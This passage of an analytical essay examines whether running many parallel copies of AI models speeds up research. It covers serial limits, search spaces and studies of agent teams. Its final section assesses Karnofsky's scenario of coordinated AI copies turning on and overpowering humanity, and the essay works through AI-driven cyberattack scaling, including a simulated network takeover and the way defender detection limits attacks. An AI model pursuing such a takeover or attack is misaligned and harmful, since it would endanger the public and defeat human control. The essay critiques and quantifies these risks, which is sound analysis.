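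However, this limit comes from how the models explore a network, and the underlying problem is in NC. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) tested a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly instead of writing out its reasoning. On networks of 32 points, the looped transformer found connections with 99% accuracy after six passes. A model that wrote out its reasoning reached 88% after 32 steps and needed 64 to get every answer right. Redesigning the model removed most of the serial work, which extra copies of the original could not have done.

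The evidence is mixed for more ordinary tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested models on long series of simple steps and found that a majority vote among several short answers did much worse than written-out reasoning with the same total number of tokens. Liu and colleagues cite a similar result for competition mathematics.

But *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) found the opposite when it made small reasoning models keep thinking after they were ready to answer. With a budget of 16,000 tokens, several parallel chains were about 22% more accurate than one prolonged chain. This is most likely because a longer chain helps when the model uses the extra steps to build on earlier ones, and a model pushed to continue may just repeat them. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* offers some support for this explanation.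 It found that parts of the models copied patterns from their earlier solutions.

### Faster copies or more of them

If the steps have to happen in order, the operator can still try to make each one faster, but running each copy faster means running fewer copies on the same chips. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025) calculates the theoretical tradeoff for 128 chips running the largest Llama 3 model. With a short context of about 4,000 tokens, the chips could run one copy at up to 776 tokens a second, or about 12,000 copies at 28 tokens a second each.

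The single copy is 28 times faster than each of the 12,000 slower copies, but together the slower copies produce more than 400 times as much text. By Amdahl's law, the single copy finishes first if more than about 3.6% of the job is serial. An operator could also use one fast copy for the serial parts and thousands of slow ones for the rest.

Each copy needs more memory when contexts are long, so choosing speed means giving up far fewer copies than it does with short contexts. At 128,000 tokens, the choice is between one copy at 743 tokens a second and about 380 copies at 42 tokens a second each.

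Most services fall between these extremes. According to *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026), companies usually aim to give each user a token every 50 to 100 milliseconds, which limits how many requests can share a chip. If no one is waiting for an agent's output, its chip could handle more requests at once. That makes each token cheaper but each agent slower, so a serial problem takes longer to solve.

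Developers can also increase the speed of each copy much less than the number of copies. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) calculates the maximum speed of each model, which is limited partly by the time chips need to exchange results. Davies and colleagues estimate that future hardware could exceed 2,000 tokens a second per copy, but that 10,000 would require smaller models, shorter contexts or better algorithms. The Navier–Stokes agents averaged about 41 tokens a second. At 2,000 they would be about 50 times faster, so serial reasoning that would take a century at their original speed would still take about two years.

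### A billion copies are worth 30 bits

In principle, adding copies can break a serial chain. If each step has two possible results, one copy can assume the first and another the second, and both can carry on without waiting. Looking two steps ahead takes four copies, and looking k steps ahead takes 2^k, so a billion copies are enough for about 30 steps.

The same arithmetic limits any search in which the copies try every candidate. A bit is a single yes-or-no choice, so each additional bit doubles the number of candidates. Since a billion is about 2^30, a billion times as many copies can search a space only about 30 bits larger in the same time.

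Finding an encryption key by trying every possible key is the clearest example. The table shows how long this would take if each copy tested a billion keys a second. A language model couldn't test keys that fast by writing tokens, so each copy would have to run an ordinary search program.

| Key length | One copy | A billion copies |
|---|---|---|
| 56 bits | 2.3 years | 0.07 seconds |
| 80 bits | 38 million years | 2 weeks |
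| 128 bits | about 10^22 years | 11 trillion years |

A billion copies make a huge difference for the shorter keys but no practical difference for the longest. On average, the right key turns up halfway through the search, so finding a 128-bit key would still take more than five trillion years. Even with a billion billion copies, the full search would take about 11,000 years.

### Guided search

Encryption keys are unusually hard to find because cipher designers try to remove every clue. A key with one wrong bit looks as wrong as any other wrong key. Most problems provide more clues. For example, a lock with ten dials has ten billion combinations, but if each dial clicks at the right number, a hundred tries are enough to open it.

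Knowledge that rules out all but a billionth of the candidates speeds up a search as much as running a billion copies. Greenlaw and colleagues give an invented example in which companies compete to design a product called a bandersnatch. One company has an algorithm that produces the best design in a month. Its rivals have to search about 2^100 possible designs, which would take 10^16 years at a million designs a second. If they ran a billion copies of their search, they would still need at least ten million years.

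Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, applies the evolutionary search described earlier to computer programs, with language models proposing the changes. In one test, it tried to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers using as few multiplications as possible. It found a method that takes 48, compared with 49 for a method based on Volker Strassen's work from 1969.

A method with 48 multiplications consists of three tables, each with 16 rows and 48 columns, or 2,304 numbers. Even if each number could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10^1,099 possible sets of tables. If a billion copies divided these equally, each would have about 10^1,090 to check.

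AlphaEvolve looked for improvements to a standard numerical method that adjusts the tables little by little to reduce their error, rather than searching the tables directly. The successful version came after 15 changes. Google DeepMind also says that AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of model outputs, where its predecessor FunSearch used millions. That thousandfold reduction is large, but the two systems used different language models and worked on different tasks, so it isn't a clean measure of how much guidance helps.

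Much of that guidance came from people, who supplied the numerical method and a score that rewards partial progress. Many open conjectures have no such score. A proof that seems nearly complete may need a last step as hard as the original problem. Guidance also reintroduces some serial work, because the rounds have to run in order.

### Waiting for the physical world

Some tests can't go any faster, however quickly the copies think. Human cells in a laboratory typically take about a day to divide, so growing a billion cells from one takes 30 doublings, or about a month. A billion copies of an AI would have to wait as long as human researchers do.

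Amdahl's law applies here too. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop and clinical trials take six of those years. If AI copies did all the other work instantly, the drug would still take six years, which is only about 1.7 times faster.

Running experiments side by side can remove some of the waiting. In the mouse study described earlier, the laboratory work was already done, so the agents didn't have to request a new experiment for each gene. This works when scientists know in advance what they want to test, but less well when each experiment depends on the result of the last.

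A larger experiment can speed up some parts of a vaccine trial but not others, as the 2020 trial of Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid-19 vaccine shows. The final analysis needed about 160 infections among the volunteers. With more than 40,000 people taking part, it reached that number in under four months, which would have taken longer in a smaller trial. But the American regulator also required at least two months of safety data after the last dose for half of the volunteers, and recruiting more people couldn't shorten that period.

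In some fields, researchers can simulate a result instead of waiting for it. Finding a protein's structure in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold, another Google DeepMind system, often predicts it accurately within hours, and its public database contains more than 200 million predicted structures. But to build AlphaFold, its developers needed well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had measured over several decades. Chemists can use a predicted structure to help design a drug, but they can't use it to find out whether the drug is safe to take for five years.

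A simulation can also be serial, with each step needing the result of the one before. To follow the movement of a protein's atoms, a computer usually advances in steps of about two millionths of a billionth of a second. Simulating a thousandth of a second therefore takes 500 billion steps, or nearly two months of computing at ten microseconds a step. More computers can simulate more proteins at once, or a bigger one, but they can't compute later steps before earlier ones. Folding@home, a project that uses volunteers' computers, partly avoids this problem by combining many short simulations statistically, which works for some questions about how proteins fold.

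Training an AI model is also sequential, because each update to the weights starts from the result of the last. A run with a million updates at one second each takes about 12 days. Developers can use more text in each update and make fewer updates, but beyond some point this saves very little time. They can also avoid much of the waiting by testing ideas on small models, where many experiments fit into a day. But some ideas that work on small models fail on large ones, so they eventually have to do the long run. Trammell's objection to running every experiment at once also applies here.

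Construction is probably the hardest to speed up by thinking. Engineers usually test the strength of concrete 28 days after it is poured. Factories can make the parts of a building at the same time, and simulations can catch mistakes before construction starts, but the ninth floor still has to go up before the tenth. If the copies' plan for doing more work depends on a new data centre or power station, they will have to wait for it to be built.

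The table compares several problems by how well each one divides into parts, how many possibilities it has, and how long each test takes. The times are typical rather than exact.

| Problem | Does the work divide? | Size of the search space | Time per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a 128-bit key | completely | 2^128, with no clues | a billionth of a second in the example |
| Finding a better way to multiply grids | within each round, but rounds must wait | over 10^1,000, with a score as a guide | minutes to hours |
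| Proving an open conjecture in Lean | separate attempts do, one long argument only partly | unlimited, but good ideas narrow it greatly | seconds to minutes |
| Finding the millionth row of Rule 110 | within a row, but rows must wait | nothing to search | as long as the calculation itself |
| Explaining the effects of thousands of genes | one gene per copy | thousands of genes, with a few likely explanations each | minutes to read the data, weeks to confirm in a laboratory |
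| Improving how a large model trains | small experiments do, the updates in one run don't | very large, with scores as a guide | hours for a small model, months for a large one |
| Developing a new drug | candidates do, the stages of a trial mostly don't | perhaps 10^60 small molecules | days in a dish, years in people |

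## Whether copies that communicate do better than copies that work alone

Many problems can't be fully split into independent parts, so a copy working on one part may find something that the others need. Copies that communicate can share such findings, but messages take time to write and read, and copies that all read the same messages may end up with the same idea.

### The cost of keeping in touch

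A group of N agents contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs. That is 45 pairs for ten agents, 4,950 for 100, about 50 million for 10,000 and about 500 billion for a million.

Large runs use hardly any of these possible connections. In OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run, the 10,000 agents sent about 270 messages each, or about three an hour. An agent that read every message would have received about 31,000 an hour. If messages averaged 100 tokens, that would be about three million tokens an hour, about 20 times as much as the agent wrote. A model that can take in a million tokens at once would reach that limit in about 20 minutes.

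With a million agents writing at the same rate, each would receive about 300 million tokens an hour. In *Avalon-M1*, a study of agents trained to work in teams, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) assume that a model reads 15,000 tokens a second. At that speed, an agent would need nearly six hours to read one hour's messages.

Agents that don't read enough repeat one another's work. In the experiment on 12 long tasks described earlier, some agents announced which settings they would try next so that teammates could avoid repeating those settings. Wang and colleagues checked these announcements against the records of two runs and found that a third of the announcements named settings a teammate had tried minutes before.

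One way to reduce the reading is for agents to report to a manager instead of to everyone. Zarov and colleagues compare the two arrangements with a simple model in which each connection takes up a share c of an agent's time. If all n agents talk to one another, each has n − 1 connections:

share of time spent coordinating = c × (n − 1)

A reporting tree has only n − 1 connections in total. Each one takes time from the two agents it joins, so the average is:

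share of time spent coordinating = 2c × (n − 1)/n

If each direct link takes up 1% of a member's time (c = 1%), a fully connected team of 100 would spend 99% of its time coordinating, while a tree of any size would spend less than 2%. In the study, coordination time grew more as it would in a tree. It took 12% of working time in teams of two and 30% in teams of nine. Starting from the same 12%, the tree formula gives 21% for a team of nine, and the fully connected formula gives 96%.

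The average doesn't show that an agent at the top of a tree can still have too much to read, or that every summary leaves something out. If each manager oversees ten agents, a million workers need six layers of managers, and a discovery may have to pass through 11 managers to reach a worker on the other side of the tree. If each manager passes on a crucial detail 90% of the time, the detail reaches that worker only 31% of the time.

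A shared log avoids the long chain because an agent writes a result once and any other agent can look it up. On the forum that Wang and colleagues built, agents first see a list of titles and open a full post only if its title looks useful, which saves tokens. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) added rules to prevent duplication. Agents raced to claim numbered slots, and each had to pick an approach unlike those already claimed. They were told to adopt a teammate's method only after seeing a clearly better result, and even then to keep some variation of their own.

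### Splitting one agent's budget

Coordination overhead matters most when a team gets no more computing power than a single agent. Kim, Gu and colleagues tested this in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks.

Each model worked as a single agent and in four kinds of team. In the first kind, the agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs. In the second, they reported to a coordinator. In the third, they debated as equals. In the fourth, they had a coordinator but also sent some messages directly to each other. One model was unavailable for two of the collections, so there were 260 combinations of model, arrangement and collection. Teams and single agents had the same total number of reasoning tokens, so each member of a larger team had fewer tokens to use.

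The table shows how the best and worst kinds of team changed the average score, relative to the single agent's score.

| Tasks | Single agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work with many tools | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Software repairs | 52% | −2% | −15% |
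| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The financial tasks were easy to divide, since one agent could study the news about a merger while another read the company's filings and a third assessed the effect on its operations. A Minecraft task might need only three steps in sequence: look up a recipe, put the materials in place and make the object. Teams assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although a single agent could see both immediately. Their messages used up tokens that the agents needed for the task. Across all the tasks and kinds of team, the average change in performance was almost zero.

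The study's best-known finding is that teams tend to do worse than a single agent when that agent already succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The explanation is that a good agent leaves little room for improvement, while coordination takes as much effort as ever. This is plausible, but the 45% figure is only a rough guide, because it depends on a statistical pattern that Kim and colleagues no longer treat as confirmed once they account for the data coming from just six collections. The cause is also hard to isolate from the results in the table. A single agent succeeds more than 45% of the time on both the Minecraft and office tasks, but the Minecraft tasks are also unusually sequential, and the best kind of team gained 6% on the office tasks.

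The full equation picked the best arrangement in 87% of cases held back for testing. It was much worse at predicting the scores themselves, explaining 37% of their variation, barely more than the 36% explained by a version that used only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents.

*Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), a post about an earlier version of this research, reported that agents working separately amplified errors 17.2 times. According to the later paper, this number estimates the extra work that errors cause. The paper's success rates show that these teams failed only about 1.2 times as often as a single agent. The teams also weren't making best-of-N attempts, because nothing chose the best output.

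The budgets were tiny too. A trial used 4,800 reasoning tokens on average, which an agent in the Navier–Stokes run would write in about two minutes. Four agents sharing that amount have 1,200 tokens each. Meanwhile, the total number of turns the agents took grew faster than the size of the team:

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

For ten agents, the formula gives 157 turns, about 22 times as many as a single agent took. Kim and colleagues conclude that with a fixed budget, agents have too little left to think with once a team has more than three or four members. That's a good reason not to split a small job among many copies, but we can't infer much from it about a search where every copy gets hours of its own.

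Park and colleagues compared teams of five agents with agents playing alone on two puzzle games. When the team had to share one agent's allowance of moves, it did worse than a single agent with the whole allowance. When each member had a full allowance, the team did better than five agents playing separately.

### What sharing adds to separate attempts

Those two games come from ARC-AGI-3, in which a player must work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game by playing it. The games are easy for the newest models, but Park and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which rarely finished one. They ran each of the 25 public games 64 times with a lone agent, 20 times with a team of three and 20 times with a team of five. A team succeeded if any member finished every level.

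Averaged over all the games, teams of five agents succeeded 8.0% of the time, while the best of five separate agents succeeded 2.2% of the time. It would take 33 separate agents to match the team. The team wrote nearly twice as many tokens as five separate agents, but the 33 agents would have written about five times as many as the team.

The most striking result came from a game called LP85, which teams of five finished in 13 of 20 attempts and lone agents failed all 64 times. Five agents working separately would match the teams' success rate if each had about a 19% chance of finishing, but then the odds of 64 straight failures would be roughly 1 in 700,000. So the teams clearly benefited from communicating, not just from having five attempts.

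The paper calls this a task that no single agent can solve, but 64 failures aren't enough to show that. If a lone agent had a 1% chance of success on each attempt, all 64 attempts would fail about half the time, and around 100 such agents working separately would match the team.

LP85 and one other game account for nearly nine tenths of the teams' overall advantage, and teams of five finished only four games. The figure of 33 separate agents might therefore be very different for another set of games.

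A packing problem shows more clearly how the agents help each other. The agents had to write a program that fits irregular tiles into the smallest possible rectangle. Park and colleagues ran 60 agents alone and another 60 in 20 teams of three, for three hours each. The best team filled 94.5% of the space on average, compared with 88.3% for the best lone agent. The previous record was 89.4%.

In that team, one agent suggested placing each tile where it would touch the most occupied squares. Its own program was slow, and the score hardly changed for half an hour. A second agent rebuilt the idea using only the first agent's message and made it fast enough to compare every rotation of the tiles. A third agent then also counted contact with the walls of the box. The best lone agent explored the first idea too, but didn't get as far with it in three hours.

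In another team, four GPT-5.6 Sol agents spent 96 hours shrinking a program that recognises handwritten digits. For about the first hour, the team lagged behind agents working separately, but it ended with a program of 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best of four separate agents and 2,461 for the smallest known human version.

In all these tasks, the agents could measure their progress, so they knew which teammates' ideas to copy. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a collection of command-line tasks with less reliable feedback, teams of two did no better than two separate attempts. Without a good measure of progress, agents can persuade one another to abandon the better solution, and a mistake that spreads this way does more harm because it ends several searches at once.

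### One large team or many small ones

Wang and colleagues compared three ways to use 100 agents: separately, in one team of 100, and in ten teams of ten that had no contact with each other. They counted only the best result from each arrangement. The agents again ran the small Qwen model.

Ten teams of ten beat 100 separate agents on ten of the 12 tasks, and their average score was 27% higher. The table includes four of the ten wins and both losses. The tasks use different scales, but a higher score is always better.

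| Task | Best of 100 separate agents | Best of ten teams of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a formal proof | 19.0 | 54.8 |
| Locating a source of groundwater pollution | 89.3 | 109.0 |
| Classifying the points of a network | 81.5 | 95.1 |
| Speeding up one part of a language model | 11.8 | 16.5 |
| Choosing which data to label | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Speeding up the writing of single tokens | 2.36 | 2.16 |

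Their explanation extends the formula for the best of N attempts. Suppose B agents work in teams of k, and the teams' scores have mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then:

best result ≈ μ + σ√(2 ln(B/k))

Separate agents give the most results to choose from, but their mean score is low. One big team gives a single result, so the second term is zero. Teams of ten fall in between. They produce a tenth as many results as separate agents, but they lose little from this because the second term grows so slowly with the number of results.

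If the standard deviations are equal, 100 agents do better in teams of ten than alone when working together raises the mean by about one standard deviation. With a million agents, an increase of about half a standard deviation would be enough. In the experiment, the increase ranged from 0.5 to 4.4 standard deviations. If the formula holds for a million agents, someone with that many copies and a good verifier would do better on most of these tasks by putting them in small teams than by having them work alone.

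Wang and colleagues tried larger teams on four of the tasks, and the average score fell on all four when the team grew from 64 to 100 agents. Ten teams of ten beat the team of 100 by 8% to 30%. On two of the tasks, even the best of 100 agents working alone beat the team of 100.

Copying is a likely cause. In one team of nine, six of the other eight members resubmitted a teammate's new best answer within ten minutes. Copying helps when the answer is a good starting point, but 100 agents that all build on the same answer stop exploring alternatives, while ten isolated teams can each explore a different one.

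The evidence that performance falls beyond 64 agents is thin, though. Each team size had only one or two runs per task, and if size made no difference, the scores would still fall on all four tasks one time in 16. The large teams were also at a disadvantage because their forums held thousands of posts, so the index showed only the newest 100 titles and any unread posts, while smaller teams could see everything. On the network task, two teams of 50 did best, and both reached the maximum score. So the case for dividing 100 agents into several teams is fairly strong, but the best size for each team is uncertain.

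Other experiments, with much smaller teams, also found that adding agents can make results worse. When Kim and colleagues tried teams of up to nine agents, those using Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. Zarov and colleagues let a lead agent bring in specialists, up to a set limit. On olympiad-style proofs, the teams scored 43.7% with a limit of two specialists, 45.2% with four and 39.0% with eight.

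### Managers and trained teams

Wang and colleagues also tested teams with a manager. One agent assigned work to nine others, which reported back to it and could not communicate with each other. On all three tasks with usable results, these teams did worse than both the teams with a forum and the same number of agents working alone. On the groundwater task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, below the forum teams' average of 76.5. Workers had to wait for the manager, and a useful finding reached the other workers only if the manager passed it on.

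Kim and colleagues found the opposite on financial analysis, where teams with a coordinator did best. The result probably depends on the type of work. Someone can list the parts of an analyst's report in advance and then combine them, but in an open-ended search, nobody knows at the start which finding will matter or which copy will need it.

In both of these experiments, people decided how the teams would work. Zarov and colleagues instead trained a model to organise its own teams. Each team has a CEO and specialists, which all have the same weights and communicate through channels, private messages and shared files. After each task, the training method gives every member the same credit for the team's result, regardless of what each one contributed. A time limit gives the team a reason to work in parallel.

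The teams became more hierarchical during training. In software projects, the share of specialists hired as lead engineers rose from about 1% to 11%. These leads built more than they managed, spending only 6.5% of their actions on coordination, compared with 31% for other specialists. Teammates read a lead's work 15 times as often as another colleague's. Every agent could still read any teammate's work directly, unlike the workers in Wang and colleagues' managed teams.

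Training may be the reason these teams did well. On 16 benchmarks, a team with up to eight specialists scored 3.6 percentage points higher on average than the same model working alone. Nemotron 3 Super, which has the same base model but didn't get this training, scored 2.7 points lower as a team than alone. Zarov and colleagues warn that this drop may only reflect trouble with unfamiliar tools. Still, tests that put ordinary models in a new kind of team may underestimate what trained teams can do.

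### Better results or faster ones

A team may do better than one agent only because it generates more text. To test this, Zarov and colleagues kept a single agent working until it had generated as many tokens as a team with up to eight specialists. They also ran eight separate agents and had another copy of the model choose one of their answers.

| Benchmark | One agent | One agent with the team's token budget | Eight separate agents | Team |
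|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional tasks | 21.4% | 33.0% | 25.2% | 37.0% |
| Olympiad-style proofs | 23.8% | 38.8% | 34.8% | 39.0% |
| Web research | 19.3% | 20.7% | 35.8% | 28.0% |
| Command-line tasks | 48.3% | 42.7% | 49.4% | 41.6% |

On the benchmarks where the team beat one ordinary agent, a single agent given the team's token budget achieved about four fifths of the team's gain. Separate agents did best on web research, where at least one of eight attempts often found the answer and the copy choosing among them could recognise it. The team did best on professional tasks, which required dividing up the work and combining the results. The three approaches scored about the same on average across all the benchmarks.

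But the team took only about a third as long as the single agent with the same number of tokens, averaging 48 minutes on a proof problem compared with 132. The team was also nearly twice as fast as the separate agents, which had to wait for the slowest attempt to finish and then for an answer to be chosen. These times were calculated from the agents' logs at a standard speed of 50 tokens a second, so they leave out delays such as waiting for a free chip.

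This fits Noam Brown's view that teams mostly save time. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 also fit that view, since smaller teams eventually caught up with 100 agents. The same tests are evidence against the idea that teams of 100 generally do worse than smaller ones.

Park and colleagues gave one agent five times the usual number of moves on the game LP85, as many as the whole team had, and it still never finished. On the other game they tested this way, the team finished in 15% of attempts and the lone agent in none. An agent working alone can get stuck on a wrong theory, and more moves don't help much if it spends them all on that theory. Teammates who started with different theories give it others to try.

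These results are compatible with the ones from the trained teams. A lone agent can often make progress on a proof just by thinking for longer. In an unfamiliar game, success may depend on an observation that only one of five players makes. It's hard to know beforehand which kind of difficulty the copies will face on an unsolved research problem.

Speed can grow more slowly than the number of agents. In the trained teams, the amount of code written grew roughly as N^0.66 on open-ended tasks, where N is the number of specialists, and as N^0.31 on tasks with a fixed specification. Eight specialists therefore wrote about 3.9 times as much as one on open-ended tasks and 1.9 times as much on the others. The exponent for open-ended tasks is close to the top of Ord's range for λ, but lines of code are a poor measure of progress. The fit also leaves the CEO out of N, which may lower both exponents.

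### Spending the same amount of money

Teams of a cheap model can also compete with a better model working alone. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, a team of ten Qwen agents cost about as much as one or two GPT-5.6 Sol agents. On the formal proof task, eight Qwen teams scored 52.0, while five Sol agents at the same total price scored 47.9. Across eight tasks, each side won four. This comparison prices Qwen by computer time and Sol by tokens. When both are priced by tokens, the Qwen teams won six of the eight.

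The result is impressive for a small model, but the Sol agents weren't tested as a team. A developer could pay for both better models and teamwork, so the comparison doesn't show which is the better use of money. A team of Sol agents might gain less, because an agent that already scores high has less to learn from its teammates. Wang and colleagues saw signs of this with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a stronger model than Qwen. Teams of DeepSeek agents clearly beat separate agents on only three of eight tasks.

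Members of Qwen teams also used between 1.0 and 2.2 times as many tokens as agents working alone, depending on the task. If members use twice as many tokens, a team of ten should be compared with the best of 20 separate agents, which use the same number of tokens in total. This makes only a small difference, because going from ten attempts to 20 adds only about 0.3 standard deviations to the best score.

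### From 100 agents to a million

The largest team in these controlled comparisons had 100 agents. A team of a million would be 10,000 times larger. Wang and colleagues mention earlier work with more than 1,000 agents, which a designer had arranged in a fixed network. As that network grew, its performance followed an S-shaped curve, rising and then levelling off. OpenAI's 10,000 agents solved a much harder problem than any in these experiments, but there was no smaller team to compare them with.

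An experiment with 10,000 agents would be affordable with a small model. Wang and colleagues paid about $18 per agent to run Qwen for 12 hours, so 10,000 agents would cost about $180,000, not counting the computers that score the agents' work. A million agents would cost about $18 million and need about 330,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips at the same time.

A million agents would more likely work in small teams than on one forum, with some way of passing the best ideas between teams, as OpenAI's staff did with digests during the Navier–Stokes run. It is hard to decide how often teams should share. If they never share, thousands of them may rediscover the same thing, and they can't combine ideas across teams in the way that won the packing task. If they share too often, they become one big team and start copying the same answer. Wang and colleagues kept their ten teams isolated, so their experiment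 doesn't show how much sharing would have been best.

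## What large numbers of copies would add to an attack

The most alarming form of the claim is that enough copies could overpower everyone else. The best-known version is Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), which argues that AIs no cleverer than people could defeat humanity because there could be so many of them. Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking.

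### Outnumbering humanity

Karnofsky assumes that AIs turn on people and coordinate with one another, leaving aside their reasons, and asks whether they would win. He thinks the abilities of a good remote worker would be enough, whereas earlier arguments usually relied on a superintelligent AI that could invent new weapons or manipulate anyone.

He assumes that the first human-level AI takes 10^30 arithmetic operations to train and 10^14 a second to run. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for about 300 million years, so he estimates that the training computers could run several hundred million copies for a year. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more chips, and find ways to run more copies on each chip. He compares them to a huge population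 of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

At full capacity, an H100 does about 10^15 operations a second, so his figures imply ten copies per chip, not far from Epoch AI's median estimate of five workers per chip. The number of chips is the bigger assumption. Running 300 million copies would take about 30 million H100s, and OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.1 million in 2025. At ten copies per chip, those could run 11 million copies, equal to about 0.2% of the working-age population. However, if OpenAI's chip supply grew 3.75-fold a year, the rate that Genewein and colleagues' figures imply, it would reach 30 million in about two and a half years.

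Karnofsky argues that people might not be able to stop an attack by switching off the servers, because the AIs could behave well until they were running throughout the economy. They could also recruit people to rent buildings and servers for them, or hide what they were doing on a company's own machines. He expects some warning signs, but points out that people in a revolution often avoid hopeless attacks until they see a chance to act together.

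Another objection is that many companies and governments will have AIs, which will keep one another in check. He answers that this won't help if the AIs on every side cooperate against people. That is true, but the conclusion then depends heavily on assuming that they would cooperate. If half the AIs kept working for people, humanity would have as many copies as its attackers, along with nearly all the factories, armies and power stations.

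He also writes that "what matters is the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans". This assumes that an extra copy is as useful as an extra person, and the evidence on parallel work gives good reason to doubt that. Copies of one model also share weaknesses, so a trick that stops one may stop them all.

### Which attacks suit many copies

Smaller attacks don't need enough copies to rival humanity. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) warns that even "low-tech" threats could do significant harm if thousands or millions of copies carried them out. How much extra copies help depends on the same five conditions as for any other problem: computing power, varied attempts, a way to check success, work that can be divided, and a way to combine results.

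| Activity | Can the attacker check success? | Does the work divide? | Main obstacle besides computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in software | yes, on its own computers | one program or part of a program per copy | few, if it has the software |
| Breaking into a network | yes | one target per copy, but the steps in each attack must wait | defenders may notice any step |
| Cheating people out of money | yes, when they pay | one victim per copy | waiting for replies, and banks that block payments |
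| Making a weapon that needs special materials | only with physical tests | planning does, testing much less | materials, laboratories and people |

Finding software flaws is best suited to brute force. A copy can test a suspected flaw on its own computer, so a wrong guess wastes only computing power and alerts nobody. In a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

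More copies could also help attackers use the flaws they find. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) notes that there are already more vulnerabilities than attackers have the capacity to exploit. A shortage of human time is therefore a large part of what limits attackers now, and copies are a cheap substitute for human labor.

A million copies would help far less with a weapon that needs special materials. They could produce a million plans, but most would probably be wrong, and finding the ones that work would require slow physical experiments. The attackers would also have to get supplies and help from people, who might refuse or go to the police.

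### Ten attempts at a simulated network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has measured how often a copy can complete an attack on a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates a person would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts.

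If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 97% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7^10). But ten attempts are too few to measure the rate accurately. If three of the ten succeed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and at 7%, ten more attempts would have only about an even chance of at least one success.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. If the true rates are 30% for the older Mythos and 60% for the newer one, two or three attempts by the older version are about as likely to produce a finish as one by the newer, so an attacker could easily make up the difference with more copies. It would be much harder to make up for a model that never finishes. Claude Opus 4.6, the next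 best model in April, completed 16 steps on average.

Longer attempts help too. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested attempts of up to 100 million tokens and found that each time computing power was multiplied by a given factor, progress tended to increase by a similar amount, with no sign of levelling off.

The simulation is easier than a real attack. The model starts with access to a small, vulnerable network that has no active defenders and little defensive software, and it faces no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI says it therefore can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system, and it is building harder simulations with active defences.

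The consulting firm Booz Allen has tested models on a defended network, and only Claude Mythos got from first access to full control, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. So defences don't always stop the best models, but we can't infer from one such result how often a copy would get past people who respond to what they see.

### When the defenders notice

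Real attempts on the same network stop being independent once a failure alerts the defenders. The defenders can then repair the flaw, change passwords or disconnect machines, which makes every later copy less likely to succeed.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each attempt succeeds with chance p, and defenders notice each failure with chance d. Once they notice, they shut out all later attempts. The next copy gets a try only if the last one failed unnoticed, which happens with chance r = (1 − p)(1 − d). For N attempts made one after another:

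chance of success = p × (1 − r^N) / (1 − r)

| Chance that defenders notice a failure | 10 attempts, 30% each | 1 million attempts, 30% each | 10 attempts, 0.1% each | 1 million attempts, 0.1% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | nearly 100% | 1% | nearly 100% |
| 10% | 80% | 81% | 0.6% | 1% |
| 50% | 46% | 46% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 32% | 32% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

If defenders notice half of the failures and stop the attack once they notice one, ten attempts, each with a 30% chance of success, have a 46% chance of producing at least one success, instead of 97%. Another million attempts add almost nothing. Detection lowers the odds even more when success is rare. If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance, at least one of a million unnoticed attempts would almost certainly succeed, but if defenders notice just a tenth of the failures, the chance falls to 1%.

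This is why IAPS's *Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents* focuses on detection. One of its suggestions is to set up decoy systems that attract AI attackers, so that defenders can study how they behave.

An attacker could start every attempt at once, before anyone has reacted to the first. But a thousand copies entering one network together are much easier to notice than one, and defenders might disconnect the network before any copy finishes its 32 steps.

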